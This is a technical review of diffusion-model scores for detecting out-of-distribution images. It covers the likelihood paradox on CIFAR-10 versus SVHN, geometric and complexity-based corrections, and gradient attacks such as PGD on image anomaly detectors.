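# Detecting out-of-distribution images with diffusion models, and attacks on the detectors

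## How a diffusion model scores an image, and how an attacker changes the score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data. A network that classifies chest X-rays will also classify an X-ray of a hand, possibly with high confidence, so a hospital that relies on it needs a separate check on its inputs. One way to build the check is to train a generative model, which learns what normal images look like, and flag any image that fits it badly. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have been a common choice since about 2022. Several numbers computed from a diffusion model could measure the fit. The choice of number matters because earlier generative models failed at this task in a strange way, and because an attacker who can compute how the number depends on the pixels can change the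 image to raise or lower it.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

The setting is unsupervised. Whoever builds the detector has normal images and nothing else: no class labels, no sample outliers. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, give the reason for accepting this handicap, which is that such a detector makes no assumption about the form OOD images will take. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, state the task formally. Given unlabelled images from an in-distribution source p, construct a function A(x) that returns a higher number the more likely it is that the image x came from some other source. (The opposite sign convention also occurs, for instance in Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*.)

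The detector passes images with A(x) ≤ h, where h is a chosen threshold, and raises an alarm for the rest. Without outliers to test on, one can fix only the false alarm rate in advance, because the share of outliers that pass depends on what kind of outliers they are. If 95% of held-out normal images score at or below h, about one normal image in twenty will raise an alarm.

Researchers therefore compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three normal images score 2, 3 and 5, and three outliers score 4, 6 and 7. The outlier scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 4 and 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the score still separates the two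 groups to some extent, but the outliers tend to score lower than the normal images.

The best-known reversal involves two collections of 32 × 32 colour images: CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an image's exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN, behaved the same way. Graham and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 0.061 for Glow's likelihood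 on this pair. When Glow was trained on SVHN instead, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 0.990, so flipping the sign of the score would fix the first case but ruin the second.

### Adding noise and predicting it

A diffusion model rests on a fixed recipe for spoiling images. Take an image x, a noise level t, and a draw ε of standard Gaussian noise, one independent random number for each pixel value. The noised image is

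x_t = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε

where ᾱ(t), read "alpha-bar", is the retained signal fraction. It lies close to 1 at low noise levels and falls towards 0 as t rises. At ᾱ(t) = 0.9 the image enters with weight 0.949 and the noise with weight 0.316, which leaves a grainy picture. At the last level, T, almost nothing of the image is left. In the usual discrete version there are T = 1,000 small steps, each adding noise of variance β_t, and ᾱ(t) is the product of all the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t. The formula jumps to any level directly, so a detector can work at a handful of levels without simulating the steps between.

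A neural network then learns to predict the added noise from the noised image x_t and the level t. Its prediction is written ε_θ(x_t, t). Each training step draws an image, a level and some noise, combines them using the formula, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The prediction that minimises this error is the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t, with each candidate weighted by how probable the corresponding clean image is under the training source. Because the network sees only the sum of image and noise, it must rely on regularities in the normal images it was trained on to separate the two.

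Predicting the noise and predicting the clean image amount to the same thing, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, because the noising formula ties the two together. Solving it for x, with the prediction in place of the true noise, gives

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ(t)

In one-step denoising, a single network call turns a noised image into a restored one. At high noise levels the result is blurry because it averages over many possible originals, so image generators take many small steps instead.

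### Three families of score

The oldest idea is to score an image by its likelihood, on the assumption that outliers have lower likelihood. A diffusion model's likelihood has no simple formula, but a bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), does. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gives the formula for the discrete version. The negative ELBO is a sum, L_0 + L_1 + … + L_T. The last term compares the fully noised image with pure noise and does not involve the network, and L_0 scores the final step to clean pixels. Each term in between, L_(t−1), compares two Gaussian distributions over x_(t−1), the slightly less noisy version of x_t. The model predicts one from x_t alone, and the other is calculated from x_t and the clean image.

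If both Gaussians have the same fixed variance σ_t², the comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ_t². The means have the same form, except that one contains the true noise and the other the predicted noise. So everything else cancels, and what remains is

L_(t−1) = w(t) · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with w(t) = β_t² / (2σ_t² (1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ(t)))

where E denotes the average over noise draws. Apart from its two end terms, then, the ELBO is a weighted sum of noise-prediction errors over noise levels, and a detector can use the negative ELBO as its OOD score. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, point out that one can estimate the sum by sampling a few levels at random. The weights deserve some attention. In continuous time, according to *Loss Functions in Diffusion Models* (2025), they are proportional to −SNR′(t)/SNR(t),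 where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio ᾱ(t)/(1 − ᾱ(t)), while the loss in common use for training drops them and counts every level equally. A likelihood score thus puts weights back that the training of the network left out.

A second route to the likelihood goes through the probability flow ODE, a deterministic equation that carries an image to noise. It uses the fact that the noise predictor is, up to scale, an estimate of the slope of the log-density: ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ∇log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noised training images. Heng and colleagues give the equation as

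dx_t/dt = f(x_t, t) − ½ g(t)² · ∇log p_t(x_t)

with f and g fixed by the noise schedule. Following it from a clean image ends at a point in Gaussian noise, where the density has a textbook formula. Adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes volume along the way converts that density into an estimate of the image's own log-likelihood. There is no bound here and no random noising, though the answer is only as good as the network and the numerical solver. It also keeps the weaknesses of earlier likelihood scores, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).

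A reconstruction score measures how much an image changes when the detector adds some noise to it and then restores it, rather than how probable the image is. This assumes that a model of normal images restores normal images best. Earlier detectors used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small internal code, called the bottleneck, and expand it again. Even normal images come back damaged if the bottleneck is too narrow, while every image comes back intact if it is too wide. Graham and colleagues observed that the noise level acts as the bottleneck in a diffusion model, so one trained network can provide a bottleneck of any width. Detectors differ in whether they restore the image with one network call or many, and in how they measure the distance between the restoration and the original. The simplest measure is the squared difference between pixels. LPIPS, a common alternative,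 compares features from a pretrained classification network, so a slight shift in texture counts for less than a changed object.

Path statistics describe the shape of the same deterministic path from image to noise, rather than the density at its end. Heng and colleagues record the network's output at each step. The output's size measures how fast the image is moving, and its change from step to step measures how sharply the path bends. Their theory implies that outliers should have different values from normal images, but not whether those values should be larger or smaller. Their detector therefore fits a density to the values of normal images and flags images whose values are rare under it. There are also scores beyond these three families. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), for example, combines a reconstruction score with a measure of how strongly the network's internal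 features respond to small changes in the noised image.

### The identity that links reconstruction to likelihood

Likelihood and reconstruction sound like rival ideas. For one-step denoising and pixel distance they are very nearly the same idea, and two lines of algebra show it. Substitute the noising formula for x_t in the formula for the restored image:

x̂ = (√ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε − √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ(t)

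The first term is just x. Subtract it from both sides and take squared lengths:

‖x̂ − x‖² = ((1 − ᾱ(t)) / ᾱ(t)) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The left side is the reconstruction score. The right side is the noise-prediction error times a factor that depends on the noise level but not the image. The ELBO's term at that noise level is the same error times a different factor, w(t), so a one-step pixel reconstruction score is a single rescaled ELBO term.

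When ᾱ(t) = 0.9, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so the squared reconstruction error is a ninth of the squared noise-prediction error, and each pixel's error is a third of the error in its predicted noise. For a single pixel with value 0.5 and a noise draw of 1.2, the noised value is 0.949 × 0.5 + 0.316 × 1.2 = 0.854. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the restored value is (0.854 − 0.316 × 0.9)/0.949 = 0.6. The noise prediction is off by 0.3 and the pixel by 0.1, so the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01. This noise level is realistic. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) restores photographs of manufactured parts in one step from level 100 of 1,000, where ᾱ(t) is about 0.9 on the standard linear schedule.

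At a given noise level, and with the same noise draws, the reconstruction score and the ELBO term differ only by a positive constant factor. That factor doesn't change how images are ranked, so the two scores have exactly the same AUROC on any pair of datasets. If one reverses the ranking of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the other does too. This partly weakens a common argument for reconstruction, that it avoids the problems of likelihood. As Javid and colleagues put it, a low restoration error shows that an image is easy to denoise, which doesn't mean the image is normal.

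The identity has limits, and any real advantage of reconstruction must come from cases beyond them. Combining several levels changes the weights. Relative to the plain noise-prediction error, a reconstruction error counts 1/9 at ᾱ(t) = 0.9, 1 at ᾱ(t) = 0.5 and 9 at ᾱ(t) = 0.1, so a straight sum of reconstruction errors gives more weight to the noisier levels. The result is still a weighted sum of the ELBO's ingredients, but with different weights from the ELBO's own. The identity no longer holds when restoration takes many calls, because each later call works on the output of the one before. It also fails when the error is measured with LPIPS, which does not measure pixel differences. Graham and colleagues use both many-call restoration and LPIPS, and they also standardise the error at each level against normal images. Cao and colleagues restore in one step but score an image by the largest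 value in a smoothed map of the errors, compared with the same map for normal images. The identity then holds for each pixel, but the final score is no longer an ELBO term.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker adds a small perturbation to an image before the detector scores it. The perturbation can lower A(x) so that an outlier looks normal and a defective part passes inspection, or raise A(x) so that a normal image triggers an alarm. Enough false alarms give operators reason to ignore them. Cao and colleagues require that the perturbation leave the image's true status unchanged, so a scratched part must still show its scratch. Otherwise the attacker could paint out the scratch, and passing the image would be the correct result.

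The attack budget ρ enforces the condition. Under an l-infinity budget, no pixel value may change by more than ρ. Under an l2 budget, the whole perturbation, treated as one vector, may have a Euclidean length of at most ρ. Cao and colleagues set ρ to 2/255 for l-infinity, which is two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and to 0.2 for l2. The l-infinity budget allows much larger perturbations. Their images have 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length about 3.5, some seventeen times the l2 limit. A detector that withstands the l2 attack but not the l-infinity attack may therefore have done so only because the l2 budget was smaller.

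The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they have the network's weights, the noise schedule and the formula for the score, and can compute the gradient of A(x) with respect to every pixel. This assumption is pessimistic for a private inspection system but quite realistic for a detector built on a published diffusion model. An attack is adaptive if it is designed with full knowledge of the detector, including any defence inside it.

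Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns the gradient into an attack. Starting from the clean image, it repeats the step

x_(n+1) = Π[x_n + η · s · sign(∇A(x_n))]

where η is a small step size and s sets the direction, +1 for a normal image and −1 for an outlier. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. For an l2 budget the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and Π shrinks the whole perturbation when it grows too long. The threshold h appears nowhere. The attacker only has to move the score, and moving it far enough defeats any threshold.

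Robust AUROC is the AUROC after such an attack on both the normal and abnormal test images. Cao and colleagues ran PGD at ρ = 2/255 against five published detectors not based on diffusion, using photographs of toothbrushes from MVTec AD, a standard collection of industrial defects. The AUROCs were between 0.853 and 1.000 before the attack. All five were 0 afterwards, which means every perturbed normal image scored higher than every perturbed defective one.

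At a fixed noise level and noise draw, the one-step reconstruction error and the ELBO term differ only by a positive constant factor. Their gradients therefore have the same sign and direction, and PGD takes the same steps on either one. A perturbation that raises a normal image's one-step reconstruction error also lowers its likelihood term.

One difficulty for PGD is that diffusion detectors usually draw fresh noise each time they compute an ELBO or reconstruction score, so a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws and takes the PGD step along that average. Cao and colleagues use 20 draws for each gradient, which modestly lowers their own detector's AUROC further.

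Some detectors also contain a step that makes gradients hard to compute, such as an optimisation loop or a long chain of network calls. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the detector unchanged to get the score, but replaces that step with a simple substitute when computing the gradient. Cao and colleagues apply it to an autoencoder-based detector that runs an optimisation loop as its defence and to their own diffusion detector for comparison.

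## The case that diffusion likelihood fails as earlier likelihoods did

A likelihood score can fail without any attacker. Glow, for example, gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs. One view is that the likelihood of an image's pixels is the wrong quantity to threshold, whatever model computes it. A diffusion model could then fail as Glow did, even though its samples are less crude. The opposing view is that a model that can generate convincing photographs may also give real ones the higher likelihood.

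Heng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and used its negative ELBO as the OOD score. Against SVHN the AUROC was 0.091, hardly better than Glow's 0.061. An AUROC this low means that the score separates the two datasets well but in the wrong order, usually rating SVHN images as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images. Against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other categories, the same model's AUROC was 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

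As with Glow, flipping the sign of the score does not fix the problem. When Heng and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the AUROC was 0.105 against SVHN (house numbers) and 0.814 against CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Flipping the sign would raise the first to 0.895 but lower the second to 0.186. Both results come from the same normal data, so someone who has only normal images cannot tell which sign to use.

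Two other groups reached the same result with different methods. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, computed diffusion likelihoods with the probability flow ODE instead of the ELBO. To check whether numerical error was responsible, they took more solver steps and more random samples for the volume term, but the order of the two datasets did not change. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used flow matching, a newer method in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to images along straight lines. This also gives an ODE, from which a likelihood can be computed. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood score in all three studies.

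| Trained on | Outliers | Heng and colleagues (diffusion, ELBO) | Kamkari and colleagues (diffusion, ODE) | Bomatter and colleagues (flow matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 0.360 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.877 | 0.728 |

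The studies report closely matching results wherever they use SVHN, so the failure is not specific to one network, training recipe or way of computing the likelihood.

### A derivation with Gaussian pixels

A small example shows how a noise-prediction error can come out lower for an outlier. Suppose the pixels of a normal image are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance s². Add noise of variance n²:

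y = x + n · ε

(The usual noising formula gives this after division by √ᾱ(t), with n² = (1 − ᾱ(t))/ᾱ(t).) For such data the best possible noise predictor is linear:

ε̂ = n · y / (s² + n²)

Substituting y gives the error on one pixel:

ε − ε̂ = (s² · ε − n · x) / (s² + n²)

Now feed in a test image whose pixels have some other variance v. The noise is independent of the image, so the cross term averages to zero, and the expected squared error is

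E(ε − ε̂)² = (s⁴ + n² · v) / (s² + n²)²

If s² = 0.09 and n² = 0.01, the predictor returns y and the formula reduces to 0.81 + v. A textured image from the training source has v = 0.09 and scores 0.90. A nearly flat outlier with v = 0.0025 scores about 0.81, so it looks more normal than the textured image. The gap is modest for one pixel, but when scores are averaged over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, it is nearly three times the random variation in the difference between two images' scores, which would put the AUROC at about 0.002.

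This happens because the predictor's noise estimate includes part of what the image contributes to y, and a flat image contributes less. The coefficient of v in the error formula is positive at every noise level, so no reweighting of the levels would change the order in this example.

Training on the flat images instead (s² = 0.0025, same noise) gives the opposite outcome. The flat images score 0.2 and the textured ones 5.8, so the textured images are easy to detect. The example therefore reproduces both directions of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN results.

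Nothing is wrong with this denoiser. It is optimal for its source, and the exact Gaussian density ranks the two images the same way, because the log-density per pixel averages −v/(2s²) plus a constant. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general statement of the point, which they take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the normal source, Q the source of the outliers and p_θ the model. Then

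E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a source is, and KL is a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Likelihood works, on average, when the left side is positive. A perfect model makes KL(P‖p_θ) zero, but if the outliers have much lower entropy than the normal images, the entropy difference can still outweigh the mismatch term KL(Q‖p_θ). In the Gaussian example the mismatch term is +1.31 per pixel and the entropy difference −1.79, so the total is −0.49 in favour of the outlier.

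### What the example leaves out

Unlike real images, the example has no structure. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves v unchanged, so the linear denoiser would give the photograph and the shuffled version the same expected score.

In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) completely reversed Glow's ranking by adding very faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which then had lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so variance alone predicts the direction of the original ranking but not the reversal. (They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but a rise of 0.00004 fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, less than two brightness steps out of 255.) Kim and Yoon found the same effect in their own Glow models, where the AUROC approached 1 once the noise on SVHN had a standard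 deviation above about 0.01. Faint noise barely changes pixel variance, but it makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, especially in smooth images.

Both of those tests used Glow. Bomatter and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for flow matching, because their normal images and outliers had the same subjects. They used CIFAR-10 test photographs as normal images and artificially damaged copies as outliers. The likelihood score had an AUROC of 1.00 on copies with added Gaussian noise, but 0.20 on blurred copies and 0.19 on copies with altered contrast. The model therefore tended to give the blurred and contrast-altered copies higher likelihoods than the undamaged photographs.

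Lu and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, to rank the CIFAR-10 test images by density. The ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with how well each image compresses as a JPEG, and of 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++, an unrelated kind of model that predicts one pixel at a time. They also retrained Glow on only the tenth of CIFAR-10 to which it had given the lowest density, which were the busiest images, and the ranking barely changed. Training on a single busy image still gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 with the original ranking. PixelCNN++ had a correlation of only 0.13 in that single-image test, and they did not retrain a diffusion model, so the result may not fully carry over to diffusion. Still, it is hard to read Glow's likelihood as a measure of resemblance to the training set.

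### High density with little probability mass

A model can assign high likelihood to house numbers yet never generate one, because likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. How often the model produces some kind of image depends on probability mass, which is the density multiplied by the volume those images cover.

This is already true of the Gaussian example, where the density peaks at a uniform grey image, but a draw of 3,072 pixels almost always has a variance between 0.083 and 0.097, so flat images practically never turn up. One response is the typicality test, which flags an image if its likelihood is unusually far from the average in either direction. It would work perfectly in the Gaussian example. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from using a diffusion likelihood this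 way, with SVHN among the outliers. For flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues found that the test raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it against CelebA from 0.496 to 0.421. Real photographs vary widely in likelihood, and CIFAR-10 contained the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods, so an unusual likelihood is weak evidence of an outlier.

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how the density can be so high. Natural images lie close to lower-dimensional surfaces within the space of all possible pixel values. Simple images lie on surfaces of lower dimension than complex ones because there are fewer independent ways to vary them. They illustrate this in three dimensions with a model made of two Gaussian blobs far apart. The blob for normal data is wide in two directions and thin in the third, while the blob for outliers is wide in one direction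 and thin in the other two.

Suppose the wide directions have standard deviation 1, the thin ones have 0.0001, and the needle holds a thousandth of the probability. The needle has one more thin direction than the pancake, which multiplies its peak density by 10,000, and its smaller share divides that by about 1,000. The density at the needle's centre is therefore about ten times that at the pancake's, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. The effect grows quickly with dimension. If a thin direction is ten times thinner than a wide one and the outliers have 101 fewer dimensions, they can hold a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so small that no one would ever see a sample from them, and still have ten times the density.

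This also explains the direction of the failure. When a model trained on SVHN is tested on CIFAR-10, the outliers have more dimensions than the normal images. If the model assigned high density across their larger volume, they would hold a large share of the probability, and the model would generate images like them. Because it doesn't generate such images, the density there must be low.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a badly fitted model. Zhang and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that Kamkari and colleagues discuss, blame estimation error. They argue that the true CIFAR-10 source presumably gives house numbers no density, so a model that gives them a lot is wrong. They have a point, and it also limits the entropy argument. If the true source never produces house numbers, a perfect model would have an infinite mismatch term KL(Q‖p_θ) and would reject them. But training is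 unlikely to remove the error, because the training loss depends on the density at training images, and a narrow spike elsewhere that holds 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability barely lowers that density.

Kamkari and colleagues also tested this directly by replacing the CIFAR-10 photographs with the diffusion model's own samples, which fit the model's distribution by construction, and comparing their likelihoods with SVHN's. The AUROC was 0.000, so even images the model had just generated ranked below house numbers. They could not fully explain this, because the samples also had lower likelihood than real photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar result for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features of an image classifier. As the mixture's covariance moved towards a trivial one, it fit held-out normal data worse but detected outliers better.

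The geometric account shows that density can spike on simple images and that such a spike needs little probability mass, but it doesn't explain why the spike should fall on SVHN in particular. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier work which found that convolutional architectures respond mainly to local pixel correlations, which are common to all natural images. They hypothesize that diffusion models behave similarly.

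### Likelihood paired with intrinsic dimension

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying on the surface where the model concentrates its density. A high likelihood is reliable evidence that an image is in-distribution only if this dimension is also high. Kamkari and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each and accept an image only if it passes both.

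To estimate the dimension, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and use the network to compute the slope of the log-density at each one. Close to a surface, these slopes point straight back towards it and together span the directions perpendicular to it. The method stacks the slopes into a matrix, counts the singular values above a cutoff, and subtracts that count from the image's 3,072 dimensions to get the number of directions along the surface. They set the cutoff using only normal data, adjusting it until the average estimate on 80 training images matches that of a standard method based on nearest neighbours.

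On their diffusion models, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.064 to 0.944, while SVHN against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.996. CelebA against SVHN rose from 0.087 to 0.747, and CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.360 to 0.648. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.528 to 0.560, which makes sense because neither dataset is much simpler than the other. With the model's own samples in place of CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.000 to 0.987, which is good evidence for the geometric account.

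The results are weaker evidence for a working detector, because of how the AUROC is computed. A false alarm rate fixes the threshold when there is one score, but with two scores many pairs of thresholds give the same rate, and the reported AUROC uses whichever pair catches the most outliers. Finding that pair requires labelled outliers, which an unsupervised detector does not have. In the ablation, intrinsic dimension alone scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.005 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, while likelihood alone scored 0.064 and 0.996. The test that uses both matches the better result in each case, as it would if the evaluation had ignored the other score. A detector in use needs a single pair of thresholds, chosen before any outlier arrives, so its AUROC could be lower.

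Two thresholds are not enough, though. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced intrinsic dimension with the length of the slope vector, the AUROC for clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) against handwritten digits (MNIST) stayed at 0.240, compared with 0.912 for intrinsic dimension.

Computation is another obstacle. The matrix needs more columns than the image has dimensions, so one small colour image requires over three thousand network evaluations. Bomatter and colleagues judge that the flow version of the estimate takes too much computation for modern flow-matching models, since it requires the full matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image.

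Lu and colleagues found that in Glow, the change-of-volume part of the likelihood almost entirely determines the ranking, with a correlation of 0.9975. Bomatter and colleagues keep the model but discard this part, and instead test whether the values at the noise end look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. On the flow-matching model whose likelihood scored 0.105 against SVHN, this test scored 0.946. CelebA remained difficult at 0.671, and the test also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds. Still, both SVHN scores came from the same trained network, so the network had the information needed to detect SVHN images, but the likelihood obscured it.

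Latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, may also help, though the evidence is mixed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that densities from such models match established detectors when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and SVHN is among the outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a latent model trained on ImageNet performed decently on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures.

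## The case that the likelihood can be corrected

The likelihood of an image depends on both what the image shows and how predictable its fine detail is. Researchers who want to keep likelihood as an OOD score argue that fine detail causes the SVHN failure and that a detector can correct for it. This is easy to try with a diffusion model, because its ELBO is a sum over noise levels and fine detail should matter most at low noise levels.

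### Loss curves by noise level

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the average noise-prediction error at each noise level for normal images and for outliers. When the normal images were simpler, the outliers had higher errors, as detection requires. For example, a model trained on SVHN had higher errors on CIFAR-10, and one trained on MNIST digits had higher errors on Fashion-MNIST clothing.

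Swapping the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets changed this. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had higher errors on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN across the noise levels. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST had higher errors on clothing than on digits at low noise levels, but lower errors at high ones.

In Goodier and Campbell's explanation, the network has to separate faint noise from fine texture at low noise levels. This is easy on a plain background, even in a kind of image the network has never seen. At high noise levels the texture is gone, and it helps to have learned what the training images generally look like. A network trained on clothing has learned what clothing looks like, but not digits.

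The crossing is good evidence for this account. It could not occur in the Gaussian-pixel example, where the flatter image has the lower error at every noise level. The Fashion-MNIST model's errors must therefore contain some information about the training source besides texture. The CIFAR-10 curves don't cross, so they are much weaker evidence of such information.

### The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio

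Earlier corrections needed something besides the model itself. Ren and colleagues compared the likelihood with that of a second model trained on perturbed images, and Serrà and colleagues offset it by the image's size after lossless compression. Goodier and Campbell take the correction from the diffusion model's own low noise levels. They define a weighted average error up to level k,

B_k = (1/k) · Σ_(t≤k) w(t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖₁, with w(t) = 0.5 + t/T

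where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Setting k = T gives B_T, which covers all levels and which they treat as the full ELBO. The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR) is

CCLR = B_k − B_T

Both terms serve as negative log-likelihoods, so this is the log-likelihood from all levels minus the log-likelihood from the low levels. Normal images should have a high ratio.

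Suppose k is a third of T, and a clothing image has B_k = 0.60 and B_T = 0.36, while a digit has B_k = 0.40 and B_T = 0.34. By B_T alone, the digit looks more normal. The ratio, B_k − B_T, is 0.24 for the clothing and 0.06 for the digit, so it correctly ranks the clothing as more normal. Fine detail counts against the clothing image in B_T, and B_k compensates for this.

Goodier and Campbell estimate both terms by noising each image at 100 levels spread over the whole range. For B_k, they repeat the pass T/k times so that the low levels get as many noise draws as the full range. They test on 1,000 images from each dataset.

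| Normal / outliers | B_T alone | k = T/2 | k = T/3 | k = T/5 | k = T/10 | k = T/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

With 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005, so the differences in AUROC between neighbouring values of k could easily be sampling noise. This helps the method, because choosing the best k would require labelled outliers.

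### The puzzle of 0.941

The 0.941 is for B_T alone, with no correction. Heng and colleagues measured 0.091 for the negative ELBO on the same pair of datasets. Goodier and Campbell call their result surprisingly good.

B_T differs slightly from the ELBO. It uses absolute errors, and its weights rise from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest, which reduces the influence of fine detail. Neither difference is a likely explanation. In Goodier and Campbell's curves, CIFAR-10 has the higher average error across the noise levels, and no set of positive weights can reverse that. Using absolute errors also leaves the order unchanged in the Gaussian-pixel example, where the average absolute error at the chosen noise level is 0.76 for the textured normal image and 0.72 for the flat outlier.

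CIFAR-10 is unlikely to have the higher average when the AUROC is 0.941. It could, because AUROC counts pairs and ignores the size of the gaps, but the gaps in the 5.9% of pairs where CIFAR-10 scores higher would have to be about sixteen times as large, on average, as the gaps in the rest. Such a large difference would be surprising because the errors are summed over 3,072 values and averaged over a hundred noise draws.

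The simplest explanation is that the AUROC was computed with the threshold reversed, as if a high B_T marked a normal image. Undoing the reversal gives 1 − 0.941 = 0.059, close to the 0.064 that Kamkari and colleagues found for diffusion likelihoods and the 0.061 for Glow. An evaluation routine that reports whichever direction scores better would have the same effect. However, the paper's main text does not state the direction used for this figure, and the mistake could instead be in the curves.

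If the threshold was reversed, flipping the sign of the uncorrected score gives 0.941. The ratio's 0.947 to 0.964 is only slightly better, so in that case the correction might do little more than flip the sign.

This happens in the Gaussian-pixel example, where an image's pixel variance v has the coefficient n²/(s² + n²)² in the expected squared error at noise variance n². For a model trained on textured images (s² = 0.09) with a cosine noise schedule like Goodier and Campbell's, this coefficient averages 1.72 over the lower half of the noise levels and 0.99 over all of them. With k = T/2 and equal weights, the ratio is then a constant plus 0.73·v, so the textured image correctly looks more normal than the flat one. For a model trained on flat images (s² = 0.0025), the averages are 17.9 and 9.1. The ratio is then a constant plus 8.8·v, so the textured image again looks more normal, although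 it is now the outlier. Goodier and Campbell's weights change the ratio's coefficients of v but not their signs.

The crossing curves for Fashion-MNIST show that real images have structure this example lacks, so the ratio may do better on real images. The decisive test would be to train on SVHN or MNIST and use the more complex dataset as outliers. Goodier and Campbell plot loss curves for those two pairs, but their results tables contain only pairs in which the normal images are more complex.

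### Typicality with a cascaded model

The two-sided typicality test described earlier does not correct the likelihood itself. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* takes the likelihood from a cascaded model, which first models a coarse version of the image and then the missing detail given that version.

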